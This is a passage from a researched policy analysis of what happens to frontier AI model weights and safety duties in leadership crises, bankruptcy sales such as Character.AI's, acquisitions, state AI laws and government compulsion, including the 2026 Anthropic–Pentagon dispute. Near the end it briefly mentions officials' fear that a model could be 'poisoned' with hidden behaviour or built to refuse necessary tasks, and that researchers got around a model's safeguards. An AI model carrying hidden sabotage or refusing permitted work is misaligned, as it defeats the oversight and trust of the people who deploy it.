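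The promise also lapses when the company ends, which is when old models are most likely to disappear. If Anthropic dissolved, nobody would clearly have a duty to keep them. If it were sold, the terms of the sale would determine whether the buyer inherited the promise. Storing a model of Kimi K3's size for 20 years would cost only about $7,500 at today's price, excluding security, but finding a trustworthy custodian is harder. A developer could choose an outside archive in advance, pay it for several decades, give it only encrypted files, and divide the key among people who do not work for the archive. The agreement would also have to specify who could open the files after the company was gone, and for what purpose.

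### An illustrative rule for the first 72 hours

A developer would have to adapt the following example rule to its own contracts and local law. The rule takes effect when the chief executive dies, resigns, is removed, or fails to answer on two agreed channels for an hour. The safety officer on duty records the time and notifies the staff, the board and the cloud partners. In this rule, "two officers" means the interim leader and the head of safety, or their named deputies.

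| Status | Actions |
|---|---|
| Permitted for the staff on duty | Keep existing models running; install security updates; close abusive accounts; replace broken machines; pay existing bills up to a fixed limit; stop a research job; block a dangerous function; withdraw a model for up to 12 hours |
| Jointly approved by two officers | Keep a model withdrawn for longer than 12 hours; restore a model or function after a safety halt; restart paused training; loosen a safeguard; suspend a senior employee's access; make larger payments |
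| Forbidden for everyone | Release a new model; publish weights or copy them to a new place; delete weights or access records; dismiss safety staff; change this rule |

A court order or other binding legal order would override the table. If the two officers disagree, the safer existing state continues, so a blocked function stays blocked. An outside witness could keep a second copy of the record. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting assessors from four outside organisations work on site (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A developer could ask such assessors to act as witnesses if their contracts allowed it.

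The rule should renew automatically for 24 hours at a time until the board confirms an interim leader and no one with a serious claim disputes the choice. After OpenAI dismissed Altman on a Friday in 2023, the first 72 hours ended on Monday, but the two sides did not settle until late on Tuesday, so the rule would have needed two renewals.

Suppose a chief executive dies at 6 pm on a Friday. The chief operating officer takes over as interim leader, current models stay online, and Monday's release is called off. At 2 am on Saturday, the monitoring team sees criminals using one model's code-running function to attack a hospital. The duty officer blocks the function for all customers and calls the interim leader and the head of safety. The head of safety is on a plane, so her deputy joins the interim leader at 8 am, and they restore the function only for customers whose identity the company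 has checked.

On Sunday a co-founder tells an engineer to copy the weights to another data centre in case a rival faction deletes them. His fear may be sincere, but the engineer refuses and records the request. She does not have to work out whether he can give the order, because nobody has that authority until the rule expires.

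## Planning for bankruptcy and acquisition

A developer usually has months of warning before it runs out of money, so its leaders have time to plan. But a bankruptcy judge can approve the sale of the model weights to an outside buyer, and the main purpose of such a sale is to pay creditors. In the United States, a company that wants to keep operating files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which holds off creditors while the company reorganises its debts or sells its business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee instead closes the company and sells its remaining assets.

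### The first day of a Chapter 11 case

When a company files for bankruptcy, its directors and officers stay in office. The company becomes a "debtor in possession", which manages its own property but owes its creditors the duties of a trustee. The judge can appoint an outside trustee in cases of fraud, dishonesty or gross mismanagement. More often, lenders require the company to hire a restructuring specialist to run its finances as a condition of a new loan.

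Managers can carry on ordinary business without permission but need the judge's approval for anything unusual, such as selling a division. Serving an existing model is clearly ordinary business, but permanently withdrawing the company's most profitable model might not be, and creditors could object that it destroys value. A company that had published a safety policy and followed it for years could more easily argue that the withdrawal was part of its normal operations.

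When a company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes the "estate", from which creditors are paid. Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes virtually all the legal and equitable interests the company had on the day it filed, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026). The model weights are part of the estate if the company owns them.

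Filing also triggers the automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its property. An unpaid chip supplier would need the court's permission to take back machines that held the weights. The stay also bars anyone from taking control of the estate's property, so a co-founder who copied the weights for a new venture could be in contempt of court. But the Supreme Court ruled in *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021) that merely keeping estate property that someone already holds does not break this rule. So a cloud partner could probably keep its copy of the weights until the court ordered otherwise.

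The stay does not stop regulators from enforcing laws that protect public health and safety, though they generally cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process. A state could still ask a court to order a bankrupt developer to fix a dangerous model.

Chapter 11 is expensive for a company with large computing bills. The chatbot company Character.AI, discussed below, took 50 days to go from filing to auction. At $2 per chip per hour, a developer renting 100,000 older chips would owe $240 million over that period. A lender who covers such bills will usually demand a strict budget and a deadline for selling the company. Safety monitoring is an obvious cut because it uses a lot of computing power. A developer should therefore include monitoring and security staff in the first budget it negotiates, before the lender has the stronger bargaining position.

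### Weights as trade secrets

Model weights have commonly been protected, if at all, as trade secrets, according to the law firm Baker Donelson in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. Copyright requires a human author, and no person chooses the individual numbers in a model. A patent can cover a training method but not the resulting file. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

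This makes the weights awkward to sell. If someone leaks them, the buyer may have paid for something everyone can download. Baker Donelson warns that failing companies have often cut security spending and staff, which makes it harder to prove that they protected the secret. Every extra copy also endangers the secret, so bidders would have to test the model remotely under a confidentiality agreement rather than examine the weights freely. After the sale, the buyer has to trust the seller to delete its own copies.

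A company that publishes its models' weights, as Moonshot does, cannot sell those weights as a trade secret. Trade secret law also does not stop a rival from independently training an equally good model. Because newer models keep appearing, creditors have good reason to want a quick sale, even if a slower one would give outsiders more time to check the buyer.

### Licences before and after a filing

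A company can sell only the rights it has. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (2026), Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues consider companies that adapt somebody else's model and companies that only rent access to one. They deliberately leave out companies that both develop and provide their own models, as the frontier developers do. Such a company would own much more but would still depend on licences for data, software and patents.

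Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company keep or transfer useful contracts and reject costly ones. But the company generally cannot transfer non-exclusive patent or copyright licences without the licensor's consent. Bankruptcy courts in Delaware also apply the "hypothetical test", under which a company that could not transfer a licence cannot keep it either, even if it has no plan to transfer it. A developer that might file there should obtain these consents while it can still pay for them.

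If the bankrupt company granted the licence, section 365(n) lets the licensee keep its rights to the intellectual property after the company rejects the contract, as long as the licensee keeps paying royalties. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights probably qualifies, but a contract for access to a service may not.

If OpenAI went bankrupt and rejected its licence agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft could probably keep using the models that existed on the filing date, but it could not require anyone to maintain them or build new ones. An ordinary customer who used the models over the internet would probably have only a claim for damages. Licence rights like Microsoft's generally survive a sale too, so a new owner who wanted to withdraw a dangerous model might be unable to stop Microsoft from running it.

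### Whose interests the judge weighs

Most Chapter 11 companies that sell themselves do so under section 363, which can give the buyer the assets "free and clear" of the seller's debts. The judge checks that the company has a sound business reason to sell and gave proper notice, that the price is fair, and that the buyer acted in good faith. The company looks for the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so it has some freedom to prefer a lower bid that is more likely to close or that saves jobs.

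Lenders, other creditors, shareholders and contract partners can object to a sale. State attorneys general and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, can also object. Members of the public who might be harmed by the buyer's use of a model usually have no standing to object themselves.

Congress has made special rules for two groups of outsiders. Hospital patients can have an ombudsman who reports to the court on the quality of their care. Section 363(b)(1) protects consumers by restricting sales of personal data that would break the company's privacy policy. The company can make such a sale only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and a hearing is held at which nobody shows that the sale would break other laws.

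The genetic testing company 23andMe tested this rule in 2025, when it sold the data of millions of customers to a nonprofit affiliated with its founder. Baker Donelson recounts that the judge considered only the formal privacy policy in force on the filing date, not earlier statements on the company's website. He also held that state privacy laws continued to apply.

No similar provision exists for AI safety, but a state could raise it indirectly. Federal law requires a bankrupt company to obey state law while it operates. In *Midlantic* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that a trustee could not abandon a site full of toxic waste oil in violation of state laws that protected the public from a known hazard. A state might cite this case to oppose the sale of a model that could help people make biological weapons. Its argument would be weaker than the one in *Midlantic*, because selling property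 is different from abandoning it and no state law clearly forbids such a sale. A judge can therefore consider safety if someone raises it under a specific law, but does not have to investigate it unprompted.

### Character.AI before the auction

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose service lets people talk with invented characters, is the best documented so far of any company with its own AI models. The company was not a frontier developer by then. In August 2024 Google had hired its two founders and part of its research team, and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to Character.AI's technology. After that, the company relied increasingly on other developers' open models.

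Families had sued Character.ai over the suicides and self-harm of teenagers who used its chatbots. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that a bank spent about a year looking for a buyer, but the lawsuits and regulatory investigations put off most of those it approached. In September 2026 a committee of independent directors compared two further proposals, considering among other things whether the company could operate safely after a deal. Disney paid $7.5 million in advance and took on most of the staff.

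Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney became the "stalking horse", the bidder whose agreed price sets the minimum for an auction. It did not want the app, and offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. A rival had to offer at least $21.7 million to take its place, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*.

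Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia told the court on October 14 what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions, including better age checks, crisis safeguards, the removal of characters posing as doctors, and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale. The company had already stopped open-ended chats for users under 18, but the states pointed out that this restriction was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it.

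The company's standard sale contract, filed on November 5, included none of the states' nine conditions and offered the assets "as is", according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for everything Disney had left out, at $10 million. The purchase list covered all the AI models and weights, the app, the brand, and users' accounts and chats, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

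The signed contract contained promises from Character.AI about privacy and age checks, but they lapsed on the day the sale closed. The contract also required a court order that would shield the buyer from claims over past chats and impose no duties the buyer had not accepted (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer could therefore refuse to complete the purchase if the judge added the states' conditions.

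### The attorneys general and the models

By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale involved more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data in a sale. On October 30, the judge had declined to require a privacy ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee appointed one on November 18.

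Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that on November 20 the states also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data, one involving Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and the other Everalbum, a photo app. Jones adds that a model can retain personal information from its training, so deleting the original chats may not remove it.

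This argument gives a state a way to challenge the sale of weights, but it depends on how the company trained the model, not on what the model can do. It would not apply to a frontier model trained entirely on lawful data, even if that model were far more dangerous than Character.AI's models.

The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on November 24, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was backing it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). A developer's board would need to know who was backing a bidder before it could judge whether the bidder could protect the weights.

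Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that adult users' information would move with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not.

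That concession probably doesn't fully meet one of the states' main objections. The states believe the company misclassified many minors as adults because it relied for years on the ages users gave. The announcement also lists the AI models as part of the sale without excluding any trained on minors' chats. As of early December 2026, neither sale is final. The judge will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8 and could still reject the sales or ask for changes. The company hopes to close both around December 31.

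### FTX's stake in Anthropic

When an investor in a developer fails, the court sells the investor's shares in the developer, and the developer keeps its model weights. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic before FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, handed control of the exchange to John Ray, a restructuring specialist who had overseen Enron's liquidation. The Anthropic shares became part of FTX's bankruptcy estate, and Anthropic continued to train and sell models.

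In February 2024 a Delaware judge allowed FTX to sell its stake in Anthropic, by then just under 8% of the company. FTX sold it in two rounds that year for about $1.3 billion, which helped it repay its customers. The shares carried no votes, so the buyers gained no say over Anthropic's models. Anthropic could also influence who bought them, and it reportedly ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds.

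The result might have been different if FTX had held a controlling stake. A bankruptcy trustee can usually vote the shares in an estate, subject to the company's charter, and could use a majority to replace the directors. A developer should therefore check what would happen to a founder's extra votes if the founder went bankrupt, just as it would for a founder's death.

The bankruptcy of a cloud partner would be more disruptive. The developer would still own any weights stored on the partner's machines, but the machines would be part of the partner's bankruptcy estate, and the stay could prevent the developer from removing the weights promptly. The developer should keep an encrypted copy elsewhere and have the right to delete its files remotely.

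### Mergers, and deals that hire the staff

A healthy developer can also be acquired, and what happens to its duties depends on the form of the deal. If someone buys its shares, the company keeps its contracts and legal duties. In a merger, the surviving company normally inherits all of the other company's assets and duties. A buyer of assets can choose which contracts and debts to take on. In a hire-and-license deal, a larger company hires the most valuable staff and pays for permission to use the technology, while the original company continues to exist without those employees.

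| Deal | Weights | Staff | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and SpaceX, February 2026 | Stayed with xAI, now owned by SpaceX | Moved with the company | Stayed with xAI, under a new parent |
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | Inflection kept them and licensed them to Microsoft | Most joined Microsoft | Stayed with Inflection |
| Windsurf, Google and Cognition, July 2025 | Google got a licence, and Cognition bought the company | About 40 joined Google, and the rest went to Cognition | Stayed with Windsurf, under Cognition |

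SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, valuing xAI at $250 billion. According to Reuters, it kept xAI as a separate subsidiary, which would help protect SpaceX from xAI's debts. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so the merger didn't put anyone new in charge of the models. However, a safety policy depends on people who know how to apply it, and about half of xAI's 12 founders had left by the middle of the month of the merger.

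Inflection lost far more of its staff. Microsoft hired two of its three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. After the deal, it still had its model weights and its commitments, but only a few of the people who had been expected to carry out those commitments. Microsoft had made the same commitments, but for its own models.

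Windsurf made a programming tool and some of its own coding models. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others. The remaining 250 or so employees did not know who would own the company until Cognition, a rival, bought it three days later. A developer in that position would still have its weights and a lawful interim leader, but it might have lost most of the people who could judge a model's dangers.

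Suppliers can react before a deal is complete. When reports spread that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude because it did not want to supply its competitor. It restored access after Cognition took over Windsurf.

These deals can also weaken a company for years. Character.AI lost its founders to Google in 2024 and most of its staff to Disney in 2026, so few people who understood its models were left by the time of the auction. A planner should treat an offer to hire the research team as seriously as an offer to buy the whole company. Before accepting an offer to hire the team, the directors should require either that enough safety and security staff stay or that the hiring company take over monitoring the deployed models.

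### Promises, charters and contracts

A voluntary safety policy does not bind a buyer of the weights, and a buyer of the whole company can usually rewrite it. Provisions in the company's charter are stronger because changing them takes a formal vote, but they do not apply to assets the company has sold. If Anthropic sold its weights to another company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect Anthropic's directors but would have no power over the new owner.

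OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. The Charter does not specify who would decide whether a rival qualifies, and no rival has a contract with which to enforce the promise.

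OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that after the directors dismissed Sam Altman, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. The talks soon ended. OpenAI's promise to help a competitor would be least reliable in bankruptcy, because creditors would object to giving away valuable help, yet that is when OpenAI would be most likely to need another organization to take over its work.

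A contract with a specific partner, such as a promise to let an outside evaluator run tests before every release, is easier to enforce. But a bankrupt developer can reject many such contracts, leaving the evaluator with a claim for money that may be only partly paid. A buyer of the developer's assets can also decline to take on the contract.

### California, New York and the European Union

Legislation can bind a new owner who has promised nothing, but the main AI safety laws focus on whoever developed the model.

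| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers, under rules similar to California's |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and market it under their own name |

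All three continue to apply if somebody buys the developer's shares, because the company that trained the model still exists. Under SB 53, that company faces penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of its published safety framework. The new owners could weaken the framework if they published the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Whether SB 53 would cover a buyer of the weights alone is less clear. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A newly formed company that bought finished weights at an auction could argue that it had done neither. If it trained the model further, the law would probably cover it, because the computing power of the original training counts as well as that of later changes. Even then, the stricter duties would apply only if the company and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500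 million in the previous calendar year.

If such a company had no affiliates, bought the weights in December 2026, and earned $2 billion from them in 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. It could therefore serve millions of people for a year without having to publish a safety framework. Microsoft or Google would be covered from the day it bought the same weights.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 made anyone who bought full rights to a model responsible as its developer. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, so planners should check whether this clause is in the final text. The law also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

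The EU's definition also leaves unclear whether the law covers a buyer who neither developed the model nor commissioned it. European regulators would probably resist excluding such buyers, since a company could then escape the law by selling its weights to a new firm. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and a buyer of assets would have to sign it itself.

California and New York could close the gap by applying their laws to anyone who controls a frontier model, regardless of their revenue or who trained it. Until they do, a developer that wants its safety rules to outlast a sale has to make them a condition of the sale.

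### Terms to settle before the money runs out

The best place for such conditions is the bidding rules, which the court approves before the auction. The developer could admit only bidders who disclose their owners, meet a named security standard and agree to keep monitoring the models. Every bidder would then include the cost in its offer. If a judge adds conditions after a buyer has signed, the buyer has a reason to withdraw. At Character.AI, the states listed their demands a month before the buyer signed, but the company left them out of its standard contract, so another document, such as the order approving the sale, would have to include them.

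Creditors may resist conditions on the sale. If the company owes more than $1 billion and the conditions cut the best bid from $1 billion to $900 million, creditors lose $100 million to protect other people. The directors would have a better case if they had warned lenders about the conditions when the company first borrowed, so that the interest rate already reflected them. A government or charity could also pay the difference.

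A more ambitious plan is to put the weights in a separate company that has no debts and licenses them to the operating business. If the business failed, its bankruptcy estate would include the licence but not the weights. Lenders often use such "bankruptcy-remote" companies to protect their collateral, and a mission guardian could appoint the directors of this one. But a judge might combine the two companies if they had operated as one, and investors would probably pay less for shares in a business that did not own its models.

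A court can reverse a gift or cheap sale that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, or sometimes earlier under state law. The same rule could apply if the directors gave a dangerous model to a secure public archive. They should therefore make the transfer while the company can still pay its debts, and keep a record of the safety reasons.

Baker Donelson recommends that customers negotiate an escrow, in which a third party stores the weights and releases them to the customers if the developer becomes insolvent. This is sensible for a small model that a hospital depends on, but releasing a frontier model's weights would give customers new copies just when the developer was least able to supervise them. The escrow agent could instead release the weights to a cloud company that already meets the required security standard. That company would run the model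 for the customers until the bankruptcy court had approved a buyer.

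## Planning for government compulsion or seizure

A government can take control of a developer within an evening, even when the developer's leaders are all in place. It may also be the only body able to step in after a leadership collapse. In either case, an interim leader or an engineer will receive an instruction from an official and have to work out whether the law requires the company to follow it, which depends on the power the official is using.

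### Five forms of state control

| Form | Main US legal basis | Who signs | How fast it works | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order, which puts the government ahead of other customers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | An official using power delegated by the president | The company normally has 10 to 15 working days to accept or reject it, and only hours in some emergencies | Ask the Commerce Department for relief, then sue |
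| Contract condition, or exclusion from contracts | Procurement law, including two supply-chain statutes | The head of the agency | A condition applies once the company signs; an exclusion can apply at once | Decline the contract, or sue over the exclusion |
| Export control | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | On receipt of a letter | Apply for a licence or appeal within the department; courts can review little beyond constitutional claims |
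| Court-ordered control | State company law, or a federal law the government is enforcing | A judge | Hours for a temporary order, weeks or months for a custodian | Appeal, and ask for a stay |
| Seizure | A statute that allows it | The president | The same day | Ask a court for an emergency injunction, and claim compensation |

Priority orders, contract conditions and export controls leave a company's managers in place, but a court can replace them. In Delaware, a judge can appoint a custodian to run a company if its directors or shareholders are so divided that the business is suffering. In 2015 a judge there ordered a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two co-founders had deadlocked, and the sale took until 2018. A custodian could end a fight between two rival boards of an AI developer. But most custodians are lawyers, who would have to rely on the quarrelling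 staff for advice about the model weights. The company should therefore be ready to suggest someone who understands the weights.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract and fulfil it before its other orders, if this is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The government still pays for what it gets. The Pentagon uses this power about 300,000 times a year, mostly for routine purchases of military equipment.

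Anyone who wilfully refuses a valid order faces a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, but its officers would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order. A company that breaks other contracts to comply does not owe damages to the affected customers.

The Act also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report their largest training runs, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the developers protected those weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

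The original Act allowed the president to requisition property as well, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so a developer's lawyers should first check that the power in question is still in force.

### The steel seizure of 1952

On April 8, 1952, a few hours before a strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. He argued that soldiers in Korea could not do without steel. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on and manage the mills for the government.

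The companies sued at once. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was illegal. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found no basis for the seizure in either. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Judges today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had approved the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman's claim was very weak.

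A president who wanted to seize a developer would therefore look for a statute. The Military Selective Service Act still allows the president to take over a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. No court has decided whether a data centre counts as a plant under the Act, or whether model weights are among the "articles or materials" the government can order.

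The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days. A developer that won its case as quickly would get its offices and computers back, but it could not rule out that officials had kept a copy of the weights.

### Orders for weights, and orders to retrain

The Defense Production Act covers products, services and technical information, which probably includes AI models. The extent of the government's authority under the Act depends on what it orders.

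The government could most easily defend an order for more of an existing service on the usual terms. For example, it might tell a developer to reserve computing power for the army's use of a model before serving anyone else. The government has used the Act in much the same way for decades to obtain steel and aircraft parts.

An order for the same model without its usage restrictions is harder to judge. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that the phrase is about prices and delivery, and that Congress did not mean to give suppliers a veto over how the army uses what it buys.

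An order to retrain a model to do things it now refuses to do would be the most legally doubtful. A supplier can also reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model may be a new product. This argument is weaker for a company that already makes special versions for the government, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. The developer could also claim that the order violated its freedom of speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI asked a court to order it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the question is still open.

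An order to hand over the weights could matter more than an order to retrain the model, because government engineers with the weights could train away the refusals themselves. A developer that has only sold access could argue that it does not supply weights to anyone, but its position would be weaker if it had already placed copies in government clouds.

The government would find it harder to take over the staff. Outside a military draft, it generally cannot make a civilian engineer keep working for a company. If most of the researchers resigned in protest, officials would have a model they could run but might struggle to improve.

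### Anthropic's refusal in February 2026

The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, threatened to use two of these powers against Anthropic in February 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The US military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

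On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, its partners and other agencies. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

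Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether he could.

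The military kept operational control of its Claude models throughout. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract. New leaders at Anthropic who wanted to withdraw Claude from the military could have ended the contract but not switched off the model.

### Two designations and two courts

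The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its brief to the appeals court. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

| | First statute | Second statute |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
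| Early ruling | March 26: temporarily blocked the designation | April 8: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Still open | An appeal by the government | A request by Anthropic for a new hearing |

In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote after the designation was announced on social media. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. When it became clear that Anthropic had no way to do that, the government argued instead that a future version of the model might be "poisoned". On March 4, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei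 that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim, based on the steel case, *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. She found that Anthropic had not shown that he had exceeded his constitutional powers. *Youngstown* is therefore less useful to a company when a president stops buying from it than when he takes its property.

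In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas deferred much more to the government. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that he and Judge Neomi Rao found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

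The fear of a poisoned update has some basis, because nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's weights. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. The judges disagreed mainly about whether officials may treat a company as a saboteur because they no longer trust it. Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that a government that dislikes a model has the simpler option of not buying it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

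Litigation continued after the August ruling, although some reports treat that ruling as the end of the matter. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the California case as closed on August 27, but only the trial court had finished with it. The government's appeal from the earlier temporary order was still open in October. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the separate Washington case as ongoing in mid-November.

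The designation under the 2018 law is still in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling stops agencies from enforcing Trump's general ban, and it cancelled Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced whether it would do so by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

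The government never fully stopped working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed cooperation on the company's Mythos model, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

### The export order of June 2026

The export order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 was a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something that did not previously require one. The department can issue such a letter without publishing it or consulting the public first. Bloomberg published this one four days later.

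S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. A single department could therefore remove a model from the market worldwide. The department had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

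The legal basis was uncertain. Export rules were written for goods, software files and technical documents, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a developer exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Sending the weights abroad would be a much clearer case of export. But a company that guesses wrong risks penalties that include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, so few would ignore such a letter while waiting for a court to interpret it.

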